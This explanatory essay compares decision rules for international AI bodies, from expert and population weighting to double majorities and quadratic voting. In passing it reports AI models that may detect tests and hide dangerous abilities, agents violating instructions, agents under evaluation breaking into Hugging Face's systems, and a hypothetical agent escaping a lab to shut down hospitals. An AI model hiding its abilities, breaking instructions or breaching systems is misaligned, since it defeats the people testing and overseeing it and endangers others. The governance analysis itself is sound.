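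Being advanced in nuclear technology doesn't guarantee good judgement about nuclear dangers. India has held a designated seat even though it tested a nuclear device in 1974 and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Politics has also influenced who counts as advanced. In 1977 the board gave the African seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the larger nuclear industry but was under apartheid rule.

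Companies hold much of the relevant knowledge about AI. According to the UN report, private firms produced 91% of the notable models in 2025. Developers largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. A state can therefore host the world's leading developer and still know little about its latest model. Computing power is also a poor guide to what a state knows, since Britain has far less of it than China but built one of the first government institutes for testing advanced AI.

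Powerful states can also influence what counts as good judgement. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that a Chinese state-backed academy is leading an effort to build a shared testing system on an international standard for AI benchmarks. He observes that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. If states earned votes by scoring well on such tests, they would have a strong incentive to control how the tests were written.

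Even where powerful states know more, they can share what they know. If the United States gave other governments its test results, their judgement would improve without changing any country's share of the votes. Some results could help attackers, so access to them would have to be restricted, but a small inspection team with members from several countries could still check them.

### Knowing the risk and wanting approval

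States that host AI developers also profit when a council approves their systems. This conflict of interest causes a different kind of error from a lack of knowledge. An uninformed state makes mistakes in both directions, while a state that profits from approval mostly makes mistakes in one. Here are three states that might vote on whether a system is safe:

| State | Says "safe" when the system is safe | Says "safe" when it is dangerous | A "safe" vote multiplies the odds of safety by | A "dangerous" vote multiplies the odds of danger by |
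|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed and neutral | 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| Poorly informed and neutral | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Well informed, but profits from approval | 96% | 64% | 1.5 | 9 |

The third state's approval is no better a sign of safety than the poorly informed state's, because it approves most of the dangerous systems too. But its objection is as good a sign of danger as the best judge's, because it gives up a profit only when the evidence is strong. A council could allow for this by counting the state's no votes more heavily than its yes votes, which has the same effect as giving the state a moderate weight and raising the threshold for approval.

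More information would help the second state but might not change the third state's vote. The third state may already understand the risk and vote yes because most of the harm would fall on other countries, as state A did in the earlier example of a risky deployment. Its vote would then reflect its interests, and giving it extra votes for its expertise would only give those interests more weight.

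States without leading AI companies can have conflicts of interest too. A government whose companies have fallen behind may call a foreign rival's system dangerous in order to delay it, so its approval would be more informative than its objection. Powerful governments also don't always side with their own companies. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced the American developer Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) describe this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* as an example of reckless discretion, because the government imposed and lifted the suspension without any statutory process.

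### When everyone makes the same mistake

In Condorcet's theorem, large groups do well because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind the log-odds weights, since we can usually estimate each answer's prior probability of being correct from data.

Suppose 101 governments all rely on the same developer's safety report. The report is misleading one time in five, and then they all get the answer wrong. When the report is sound, each government is right 75% of the time. Each government is therefore right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, compared with 98% if the governments judged independently. Adding a thousand more governments that read the same report would barely change the majority's accuracy.

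Shared errors also change how much weight the best judges should get. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose judgements are linked and treating each group as a single voter. Suppose two powerful states are each right 90% of the time, but they use the same tests and always agree. The odds that they are right are 9 to 1, the same as for one of them alone. If six independent judges who are each right 60% of the time all disagree with the pair, their combined odds are about 11 to 1, so a council should side with the six. A council that counted the two powerful states separately would calculate their odds as 81 to 1 and side with them instead.

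Shared errors are a danger in AI, because governments study models from a handful of companies, often with similar methods. The UN report warns that some models may detect tests and hide dangerous abilities. If American testers missed those abilities, British and Chinese testers might well miss them too. Weaker states aren't necessarily more independent, however, since many must rely on what the leading states and companies publish.

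Linked judgements can also make a group more accurate, if its members tend to make different mistakes. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three advisers is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, an adviser picked at random is right 60% of the time. The majority is right 81% of the time, compared with about 65% for three independent advisers of the same quality. A council may therefore gain more from a less expert state that uses different evidence than from a second expert state that repeats the first one's tests.

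### Would weighting by population make decisions more cautious?

If states' votes were weighted by population rather than wealth, poorer countries would have much more influence. In several surveys, people in those countries are less worried about AI than people in richer countries, even though they have less control over it.

In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, but only 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. In a 47-country survey published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

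The effect on a vote could be large. If we combine the Ipsos results for the United States and China alone, the share of people with a favourable view depends heavily on the weights:

| How we weight the two countries | Share who see more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|
| By population | 74% |
| By GDP | 56% |
| By AI computing power in 2025 | 46% |

On these figures, weighting by population would make decisions less cautious than weighting by wealth, and weighting by computing power would make them the most cautious. This is a reason to reconsider for anyone who supports population weights because they expect them to slow AI down.

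Wealth explains only part of the difference. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea, which is rich and technologically advanced. In a much larger poll from 2019, before chatbots became popular, 49% of people in Latin America and 47% in North America expected AI to be mostly harmful over the next twenty years, compared with only 11% in East Asia. Much of the optimism in a population-weighted vote would come from China.

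Ipsos also polls online, so in countries such as China and Indonesia it reaches people who are more urban, educated and connected than average. Weighting countries by population would magnify any error this causes. And someone who likes AI translation and shopping tools may still want strict controls on a system that could help design a pathogen.

Governments would cast the votes, so a rule that gave the United States the most votes would amplify its government's views rather than its citizens'. That government has largely favoured market-led development, as Stokel-Walker notes, although half of US citizens are mainly concerned about AI. A more cautious decision would not necessarily be more accurate either, because fearing every AI system does not help the public identify the dangerous ones.

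### Separating the facts from the decision

A council can use expertise without giving more votes to the governments that have it. One body can estimate the risks and another can decide what to do about them, and Dietrich's result suggests how to divide the work. Specialists can estimate the odds that a system is safe, and representatives of the people affected can decide how high those odds must be, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for those people.

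The United Nations has created a body for the first of these tasks, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. The selection took account of expertise, region and gender, with no more than two members from any country. The United States and China have two each, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, has one. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments.

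The panel analyses existing research. It must produce an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may publish shorter briefs whenever it chooses. It can't make rules, enforce them or recommend particular policies, and it may not examine military uses of AI. Its findings don't need UN approval, whereas governments approve the policymakers' summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line.

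The preliminary report appeared in July 2026, and the first full report is due in 2027. The panel concluded that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that AI agents have already violated instructions. It also said governments face a dilemma because they may not get good evidence of a danger until it is too late to act on it.

In September the panel published its first brief. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's finding that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that the systems would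 stay controllable. These findings are useful to a council whose members disagree about how much risk to accept, because they leave that choice to the members.

Producing the briefs quickly means they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment, which allows for extensive review, but a report on AI that took six years would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

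Critics also question the panel's independence. Members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues object that the report doesn't include these declarations. The report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without saying how much each gave. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions aren't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance AI companies it assessed. Publishing each member's declaration would let outsiders judge how serious such ties are.

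A more basic problem is that independent members can still depend on the same evidence. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel criticises developers for testing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Forty scientists from around the world may then share one company's mistake, as the 101 governments did. To provide an independent check, the panel would need its own access to models, or evidence from testers the developers don't control.

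The panel could also say more about its members' disagreements. The preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point, so a government can't tell whether three members doubted a conclusion or nineteen did. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish competing views and state how confident it is in each finding. Dietrich shows how a group could go further and combine probabilities instead of votes, without knowing how good each judge is. If two experts start from even odds and independent evidence leads them to put the chance that a system is safe at 90% and 60%, their odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 multiply to 13.5 to 1. That would satisfy a council that requires 10 to 1, but not one that requires 20 to 1. If both experts had relied on the same test, multiplying their odds would count that test twice.

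## Decision rules that could do better

Better evidence would help a council estimate the risks of an AI system, but its members would still need a rule that accounts for everyone who gains or loses. The three proposals that divided states A, B and C are a simple test of such a rule. Total welfare falls if the states adopt the first two, on risky deployment and open markets, and rises if they adopt the third, on safety tests.

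Two rows of the table use quadratic voting, in which each state receives credits to spend across the three proposals and uses *v*<sup>2</sup> credits to cast *v* votes. In both rows, states are assumed to spread their votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose.

| Rule | 1: risky deployment | 2: open markets | 3: safety test | Change in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of power-weighted votes | Passes | Passes | Fails | −28.7 million |
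| Majority of states and of power-weighted votes | Passes | Passes | Fails | −28.7 million |
| Three quarters of power-weighted votes | Passes | Fails | Fails | −22 million |
| Majority of states | Passes | Passes | Passes | −18.2 million |
| Quadratic voting, same credits for every state | Passes | Fails | Passes | −11.5 million |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Majority of states and of population | Fails | Passes | Passes | +3.8 million |
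| Quadratic voting, credits by population | Fails | Fails | Passes | +10.5 million |
| Votes by honestly reported stakes | Fails | Fails | Passes | +10.5 million |

The numbers are invented, so the kinds of mistake each rule makes matter more than the ranking. The last rule gets everything right only because the states report honestly, and they would have good reason not to.

### Two counts instead of one

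The Council of the European Union passes most laws by a double majority. A law needs the support of 55% of member states, currently 15 out of 27, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four governments must oppose a law to block it. Without that condition, Germany, France and Italy could block laws together, because nearly half of the EU's people live there.

A double majority prevents a few large states from ignoring all the others, and also prevents many small states from outvoting most of the people. In the example, Proposal 1 wins two of the three states but only a third of the people, so it fails. Proposal 2 still passes, however badly it would hurt B, because B has few people and loses both counts.

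The choice of the second count matters a great deal. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*, recommend that each government vote once and that officials count the votes twice, first equally and then by financial contribution or another agreed measure. A proposal would need more than half of each count. They found the method in a ruling by Menahem Mendel Krochmal, a seventeenth-century rabbi in Moravia. Forty of his congregation's 45 members wanted to hire a certain man as synagogue caretaker. The other five were a rich man, his sons and his sons-in-law, who together paid 60% of the tithes. Krochmal upheld the community's rule that a candidate needed a majority of both the people and the money. (He then worked out that the forty had paid most of the money for this particular salary, so their candidate got the job.)

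O'Neill and Peleg argue that a pair of 50% thresholds is easy to negotiate, because nobody can suggest a more natural number. They prefer it to basic votes, the equal allotment that the IMF gives every member, which can backfire. Suppose five members have sizes of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 10, and a proposal needs 51 votes out of 100:

| How the votes are divided | Smallest member | Three middle members | Largest member |
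|---|---|---|---|
| All by size | 12 | 16 each | 40 |
| 25 equally and 75 by size | 14 | 17 each | 35 |

In the first row, the smallest member can give the largest one a majority. In the second row, the smallest member has two more votes but no influence, because the three middle members can now pass a proposal without it and it can no longer give the largest member a majority. O'Neill and Peleg acknowledge that such cases are unlikely in large organisations.

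But their own method, which requires both a majority of states and a majority of power-weighted votes, doesn't help C. It produces the same three results as power-weighted votes alone, because A can already find a partner for both harmful proposals. Counting states protects weak countries when most of them are on the same side, but it does little when strong countries need the support of only one or two of them.

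Environmental funds use double majorities to balance donors and recipients. The Global Environment Facility requires support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that provide 60% of the contributions. In the fund that helps developing countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, if members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of all the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. Either group can therefore block conditions or spending that most of its members oppose. Rich countries accepted this rule partly because they needed China and India to stop making the chemicals. Both countries joined the ozone agreement soon after the fund was created.

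Whether the United States would accept a double majority in an AI body depends on the counts of people and states. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and the eight democracies that Forethought thinks most likely to join an AGI project have only 9%. Under the EU's percentages, China and India, with about 35% between them, could almost block a proposal by population. Blocking one by number of states would take 87 of the UN's 193 members.

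A third count, by computing power or funding, would give the United States the power to block proposals, which it would probably demand. But A would use that power to stop the safety test. Each extra count protects another group from change but also makes useful change harder, so the choice of counts has to take into account what companies may do if no proposal passes. France's reaction to the EU's rule suggests that governments judge these schemes by how they would rank against other countries. According to O'Neill and Peleg, France opposed a count by population in 1997 because it then had as many votes as Germany and would have fallen behind.

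### A veto for each kind of interest

The International Seabed Authority groups states by interest instead of weighting them by population. Its 36-member Council includes four of the largest consumers of the minerals found in the seabed, four of the largest investors in seabed mining and four of the main exporters of those minerals. Each of these groups forms a chamber, and the developing countries elected to the other seats form a fourth. Most important decisions need two thirds of the whole Council, and a majority in any chamber can block them. Three of the four large investors can therefore stop a measure that the other 33 members support. Decisions on how to share the income from mining require consensus.

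O'Neill and Peleg describe a similar rule in some commodity organisations, where exporters and importers each hold 1,000 votes and a decision needs a majority, or sometimes two thirds, on both sides.

Chambers, unlike a double majority, can protect a small group that has a lot to lose. If B belonged to a chamber of countries that sell office work abroad, that chamber could block Proposal 2. But a chamber of countries that host AI developers could block the safety test. If A, B and C each dominated a chamber, the results would be the same as under unanimity.

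Someone also has to decide which interests deserve a chamber. The Seabed Authority had fairly clear categories because officials could measure who bought and sold nickel or copper. In AI, one country may host developers, make chips, import AI services and face large job losses at once. The categories may also become outdated within a few years, and groups that hold a veto are unlikely to vote to abolish it.

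The Seabed Authority's chambers can also protect mining. When its technical commission recommends a mining or exploration plan, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, votes to reject it. An AI body that copied this rule would let a chamber of developer states block the rejection of any system the technical staff had recommended. That might be reasonable if the staff were good judges and had no ties to the developers.

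Powerful states like chambers that let them block decisions. The 1994 agreement reserved a seat among the consumers for the country with the largest economy at the time, the United States, which still didn't join.

### Supermajorities and unanimity

Raising the threshold for power-weighted votes helps the stronger members first. At a three-quarters threshold, B can block Proposal 2 with its 30% of the votes, but C can't block Proposal 1 with its 18%, because the other 82% support it. C can block it only if the threshold rises above 82%, which would give every state a veto.

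High thresholds and vetoes are often equivalent. The UN Security Council needs nine votes out of 15, including those of all five permanent members. O'Neill and Peleg point out that the same resolutions would pass if each permanent member had seven votes, the others had one each and a resolution needed 39 out of 45. They suspect governments would never accept the rule in that form, because it openly ranks some nations as several times more important than others.

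Unanimity prevents both harmful proposals, so it corrects the main failure of a power-weighted majority. But it also lets A stop the safety test, although the other two states would gain eight times as much from it as A would lose.

An organisation may be able to start with unanimity and relax it later. Majority rule can be hard to sustain when nobody can enforce decisions. Maggi and Morelli find that it gets easier when members expect to agree more often, because cooperation is then worth more to each of them. If new members may join, the best rule in their model can change from unanimity to majority voting, but never the other way. The EU has moved from unanimity to majority voting in several policy areas, though it keeps unanimity for tax and most foreign policy.

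Governments that worry about the same AI accidents might also be able to start with unanimity and give it up later. Strong states would readily accept unanimity at the start. The states that gain most when nothing changes would find it harder to give up, and for now these include the countries that host the leading AI developers.

### Votes that cost more the more you buy

Quadratic voting lets people who care more buy more votes, but each additional vote costs more than the last. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The organisers then divide the money equally among all the voters.

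Selling every vote at the same price wouldn't work because, in theory, the person who cares most would decide everything. Posner and Weyl show this with two members of a large population, Pro, who would gain $1,000 from a project, and Con, who would lose $50. If each vote costs $1 and raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, a vote is worth $10 to Pro and only 50 cents to Con, so Pro buys many votes and Con buys none. Thirty people like Con would lose $1,500 in total, but none of them would buy a vote.

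With quadratic prices, even someone with a small stake buys a little influence. If winning is worth *u* to a voter and each vote raises the chance of winning by *p*, the voter does best to maximise

*puv* − *v*<sup>2</sup>,

which gives *v* = *pu*/2. A voter who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If *p* is the same for everyone, adding up the votes is equivalent to adding up the stakes, and the side with more to gain wins. In another of Posner and Weyl's examples, 10,000 people value a park at $100 each, and 11,000 would each pay $2 to prevent it. A majority vote rejects the park, but under quadratic voting its supporters would have about 45 times as many votes as its opponents.

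One objection is that rich people can afford more votes. Suppose again that a dollar is worth one unit of welfare in A and B but six units in C, which is poorer. On Proposal 1, A's people would pay for votes as though they had 6 million units at stake, and B's as though they had 2 million. C's people have 30 million units at stake but would pay as though they had only 5 million. The risky deployment would pass by 8 to 5. Returning the money to all voters equally would reduce C's loss without changing the result.

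Equal credits remove the advantage of wealth, but the designers have to decide whether each state or each person gets the same number. If every state gets 100 credits, A and B together cast about 12 votes for the risky deployment and C casts 9.5 against it, so the deployment passes. If each state instead gets 100 credits per million people, the deployment loses by 30 votes to 20. Whoever allocates the credits therefore faces the same dispute that governments have over voting weights.

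Casella and Sanchez (2017) tested a version with equal budgets in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*. They asked Californians about four proposals for the state's 2016 ballot, including one that would have required police to report undocumented immigrants. Each person divided 100 points among the proposals to show how much they mattered. One group of 313 then chose among four ordinary votes, three slightly stronger votes, two stronger ones or a single vote with a weight of 2. As in quadratic voting, people who concentrated their votes had less total weight.

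The group's decisions were the same as under majority rule, but one set of four results is too small to show much about how the system would work in general, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from the same people. They measured welfare by the points, on a scale from 0% for deciding by coin toss to 100% for always choosing the side with more points. With people's actual votes, quadratic voting captured about two thirds of the gains that majority rule had missed. Majority rule already scored about 94% in this group, so there was little left to gain, and the difference in average scores wasn't statistically significant.

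In 36% of the simulated elections in which a minority won at least one vote, however, total welfare was lower than under majority rule. One reason may be that 40% of people chose the single strong vote, although in theory it was the best choice for only 24% of them.

Governments have more reason and more opportunity to exploit the rules of quadratic voting than voters in a survey do. A state that spends 100 credits on one proposal gets 10 votes. If it could give half the credits to an obedient ally, the two would get about 14. Quadratic voting is also less reliable in small groups, where one member can noticeably change the chance of a tie. Posner and Weyl cite simulations in which groups of a few dozen almost always reach efficient results, so the method might suit a large assembly better than a council of two superpowers and a few allies.

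Strong states would probably reject credits allocated by population for the same reason they reject votes allocated by population. Posner and Sykes, who suggest quadratic voting for international organisations, concede that it may be too new or unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

### Limits on what a majority may decide

A treaty can also forbid some decisions regardless of how states vote. Suppose it banned any decision that would make the people of a country lose more than 2 units each without compensation. This would block Proposal 1, under which people in C lose 3 units each, and Proposal 2, under which people in B lose 4. It would not block the safety test, under which people in A lose only half a unit each. Combined with one vote per state, the ban would produce the correct result on all three proposals. Combined with power-weighted votes, it would stop the two harmful proposals, but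 the safety test would still fail because the ban can't pass a proposal that lacks the votes.

No real treaty is likely to include such a broad right. B's people lose from competition, and a general right against losing work to a new technology would have stopped most technologies. A right not to face physical danger from another country's AI systems is more plausible, and would stop only Proposal 1. The treaty would have to define danger, because every system carries some risk.

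Posner and Weyl criticise judicially protected rights for protecting strongly felt interests only crudely and for sometimes causing gridlock. Rights work best for cases like torture, where nearly every breach does more harm than good, and work badly for most AI systems, where the harm has to be weighed against benefits.

Somebody also has to enforce the right against powerful members. In 2001 the UN Security Council listed a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, as a suspected supporter of terrorism. Governments froze his assets without giving him a hearing, and the Council had no court where he could appeal. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU regulation that froze his assets, ruling that it breached his fundamental rights. The Security Council established an independent ombudsperson the following year to review such cases, and it removed Kadi from the list in 2012. A court outside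 the UN had restrained a body that the great powers dominate, but Kadi was wealthy and had good lawyers, and clearing his name still took 11 years.

Strong states often accept rights on paper, especially if no court can apply them without their consent. They may also want some rights for themselves. For example, a guarantee that inspectors will not copy a company's model could make it easier for the United States or China to accept inspections.

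### Staff who don't answer to one government

An independent secretariat, the permanent staff of an international organisation, can influence decisions before anyone votes. In the EU, the Commission proposes most laws. If the Council acts without a Commission proposal, the required share of states rises from 55% to 72%. A similar rule in the three-state example would let two states pass a proposal the staff supported but require all three for any other. Staff who cared about total welfare would support only the safety test, so all three results would be right. But if the staff favoured A, the rule would work no better than A's votes.

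Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* compared 53 international bodies, using performance ratings from five donor governments and a survey of the bodies' own officials. Those that were free of government control in practice tended to perform better, but formal independence didn't guarantee that freedom. Lall argues that the main obstacle to good performance is that governments use these bodies for narrow national purposes.

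Lall illustrates the gap with two UN agencies that work on food. When he studied them, the World Food Programme (WFP) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) each had about 4,000 full-time staff, nearly universal membership and a similar governing board. In average ratings from Britain and Australia, the WFP ranked eighth of 50 organisations and the FAO ranked fifth from the bottom. Lall attributes independence in practice to certain alliances with partners other than governments, and to technically complex work, which governments find harder to control. Testing AI systems is complex work, but an AI body that relied on companies as partners might come to depend on AI developers instead of governments.

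A separate survey on 49 organisations, *Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022), had similar findings. Respondents thought organisations solved problems more effectively when their secretariats were autonomous. They saw organisations as more legitimate when they were regional and when groups other than states had access to decisions. According to Forethought's summary of the survey, open deliberation improved ratings for both problem-solving and legitimacy, and consensus rules lowered the rating for problem-solving.

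According to Forethought, the people surveyed work at international organisations, so they may be inclined to think well of independent staff. Lall's performance ratings avoid that problem because they come from governments. But donor governments may have their own reasons to like an organisation, and good performance may lead to independence rather than result from it.

Strong states usually accept a secretariat because they need someone to do the work, but they are less willing to let it act independently. Lall argues that governments have good reason to pursue shared goals before they create an organisation and national goals afterwards. They can pursue those national goals through appointments and budgets without changing the rules. For example, the World Bank's president has by custom always been an American.

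### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Governments may accept more equal terms if they negotiate early, while none of them knows who will end up strongest. People buy fire insurance for the same reason. Those whose houses never burn down would have saved money without it, but they couldn't have known that when they bought it.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to the United States and China. Suppose one of them will gain a decisive lead in AI and control 10,000 units of resources, while the other will be left with 1. If each cares about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000, then a chance *p* of winning is worth the same as a guaranteed

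10,000<sup>*p*</sup>

units. At even odds that is only 100, so both governments should much prefer a deal that gives them 5,000 each. The table also shows how Nash's bargaining rule would divide the 10,000 units as the odds change.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | What Nash's rule gives the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
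| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | about 7,350 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | about 8,850 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | about 9,850 |

An equal split remains better than a race for both countries until one of them has more than about a 92% chance of winning. But the terms a hard bargainer could expect become unequal well before that, which is a good reason to negotiate soon. Timing also matters for voting rules. In Maggi and Morelli's model, members choose their rule before they know which side they will be on, so they all want the one that works best on average.

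The benefit depends on how governments feel about risk. A government that valued every unit equally would expect 5,000.5 units from an even gamble, so it would narrowly prefer the gamble to the equal split unless it counted the cost of the race. Overconfidence on both sides could still prevent any deal.

Uncertainty about who will win the AI race leads to more equal terms only among countries that might win. The United States and China may each fear losing, but Malawi already knows that it won't win, so early talks give it no better bargaining position than late ones. A deal made under this uncertainty could make the future less dominated by one government and still leave most of the world with nothing. Even the two leaders may not be very uncertain. The more American officials believe that their country's lead in computing power decides the race, the less they will offer.

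The winner of the race would also have a strong reason to break the deal. It would owe its rival 5,000 units but could keep all 10,000, because a rival with almost no power couldn't punish it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a milder example of how commitments weaken when power shifts. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, roughly equal in nuclear strength, agreed to limit their missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was much weaker. The treaty allowed withdrawal, and American officials cited new threats from other countries, but leaving in 1975 would have been far riskier.

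Forethought discusses several ways to make an early deal last. The two countries could grow at the same pace, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations before either could gain a decisive lead. They could let AI systems enforce the terms, even against the government that built them, or jointly create an enforcement body stronger than either country. The first idea resembles past arms control, but fails if one side can build the key technology in secret. The others work only if each country can check that the enforcing systems are loyal to the agreement. Methods for aligning AI systems are imperfect, so a treaty that relied on them could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

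Early agreements can also lock in mistakes. Governments know little about how advanced AI will work, and an agreement to share resources could neglect beings whose interests nobody yet recognises. Forethought compares this with Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Many people, short of money and unfamiliar with shares, sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

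It suggests several safeguards, mostly for deals between individuals: tests of whether people understand what they are giving up, a way to cancel badly misjudged deals, and a limit on the share of their future resources people can trade away. A limit would also suit a treaty. If two governments committed only a tenth of their future resources, a mistake would harm them much less, but the deal would also do less to equalise power.

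### Fixed weights and temporary rules

Voting weights raise the same tension between reliability and flexibility. Forethought recommends fixed weights, which would stop a country from gaining votes by creating digital citizens but would become unfair if populations changed for ordinary reasons. If C's population doubled to 20 million while A and B stayed the same size, C would have 80% of the people but only 67% of the votes.

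It also matters whether the founders fix the number of votes or their share of the total. The IMF originally gave every member a fixed number of basic votes, while the votes tied to contributions increased as the Fund grew. By 2000 basic votes had fallen from about 11% of the total to about 2%, according to O'Neill and Peleg. At the Inter-American Development Bank they fell from 3% to 0.07%. The IMF's members later fixed the share of basic votes, which stopped the decline.

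Forethought would also make the whole arrangement temporary, requiring members to renegotiate it after a set number of years. They could then use what they had learned, perhaps with help from advanced AI. Intelsat's members renegotiated successfully, though three years later than its founders had planned. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which Forethought thinks may have made governments more willing to sign.

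Deadlines have their own danger, because each government will want to be in the strongest possible position when talks begin. A five-year deal on sharing AI resources could lead to a race in its fourth year. If one country is far ahead when the deal is renegotiated, the new terms will reflect its lead, and most of the benefit of agreeing early will disappear.

Much depends on what happens if the members miss the deadline, because that becomes the disagreement point for the new talks. Suppose an interim agreement divides 100 units 60–40 between two states, and the first has since become able to get 40 alone, while the second would get nothing. Under Nash's rule with equal weights, the default determines the result:

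| If the talks fail | First state gets | Second state gets |
|---|---|---|
| The interim agreement continues | 60 | 40 |
| The agreement ends | 70 | 30 |
| An equal division takes effect automatically | 50 | 50 |

The first state would be happy to let talks fail under the first default and would threaten to do so under the second. Only the third default moves the terms towards equality, and it works as long as the first state expects less than 50 from leaving. The founders would have to agree on it at the beginning, when the first state might not yet know it would be the stronger one.

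The US House of Representatives shows why an automatic default can be necessary even when the law requires a review. The Constitution calls for seats to be divided anew among the states after the census every ten years. The 1920 census found that cities had grown quickly, and members from rural states, which would have lost seats, helped to block a new division for the rest of the decade. In 1929 Congress passed a law that would reallocate seats by formula if Congress failed to act. An AI body could adopt a similar formula and limit how far any country's share could move at each review. If the limit were 10% every five years, a country that created a billion digital citizens overnight would need about 40 years to double its share.

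## How existing and proposed AI bodies would decide

Governments have announced three international bodies or forums for AI since August 2025. As announced, none of them could stop a developer from training or releasing a system.

| Body | Members | Share of the world's people | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 2 | 21% | Both governments must agree |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founders | At least 28% | Official news reports give no voting rule |
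| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | Nearly everyone | Discussion only |

### A direct line between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House in September 2026 that their governments would alert each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the presidents planned to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. That account predates the summit, so it doesn't show whether the talks took place or what they produced.

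Two governments don't need a voting rule, because either can refuse. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

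Exchanging test results could still improve any later deal. In the earlier example of two states racing to build AI, each got much worse terms when it alone recognised the danger than when both did. The more worried government therefore gains by convincing the other, and a test that the other side can repeat is more convincing than a speech. But each may suspect that the other's warning is a trick to slow it down, and a government that has just lost control of a system may prefer to keep quiet about it.

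People in other countries have no part in this channel. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and shut down hospitals in Indonesia, China could use the channel to warn the United States, but neither government has announced any duty to warn Indonesia. Other countries would still benefit if an alert stopped an accident from turning into a war, and that could matter more than anything else on the agenda. Both strong states were willing to join, probably because the arrangement requires so little of them.

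### Twenty-nine founders in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization is a Chinese initiative headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The United States did not sign. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the founders.

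The agreement commits the organisation to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", according to the Chinese state news agency, in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua reports the organisation's aims but no voting rule, and a great deal depends on that rule. With one vote each, China would have about 3% of the votes. If votes followed population, it could have as much as 59%, and if they followed GDP, as much as 73%. (These upper limits count only the eleven founders named above, and the other eighteen would bring them down.)

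Equal votes wouldn't settle who runs the organisation either. China is the host and by far the largest economy among the members named, so it may supply much of the money and staff. Lall's comparison of international bodies found that formal independence often fails to keep governments from steering an organisation in practice, and one dominant host would make such steering even harder to prevent.

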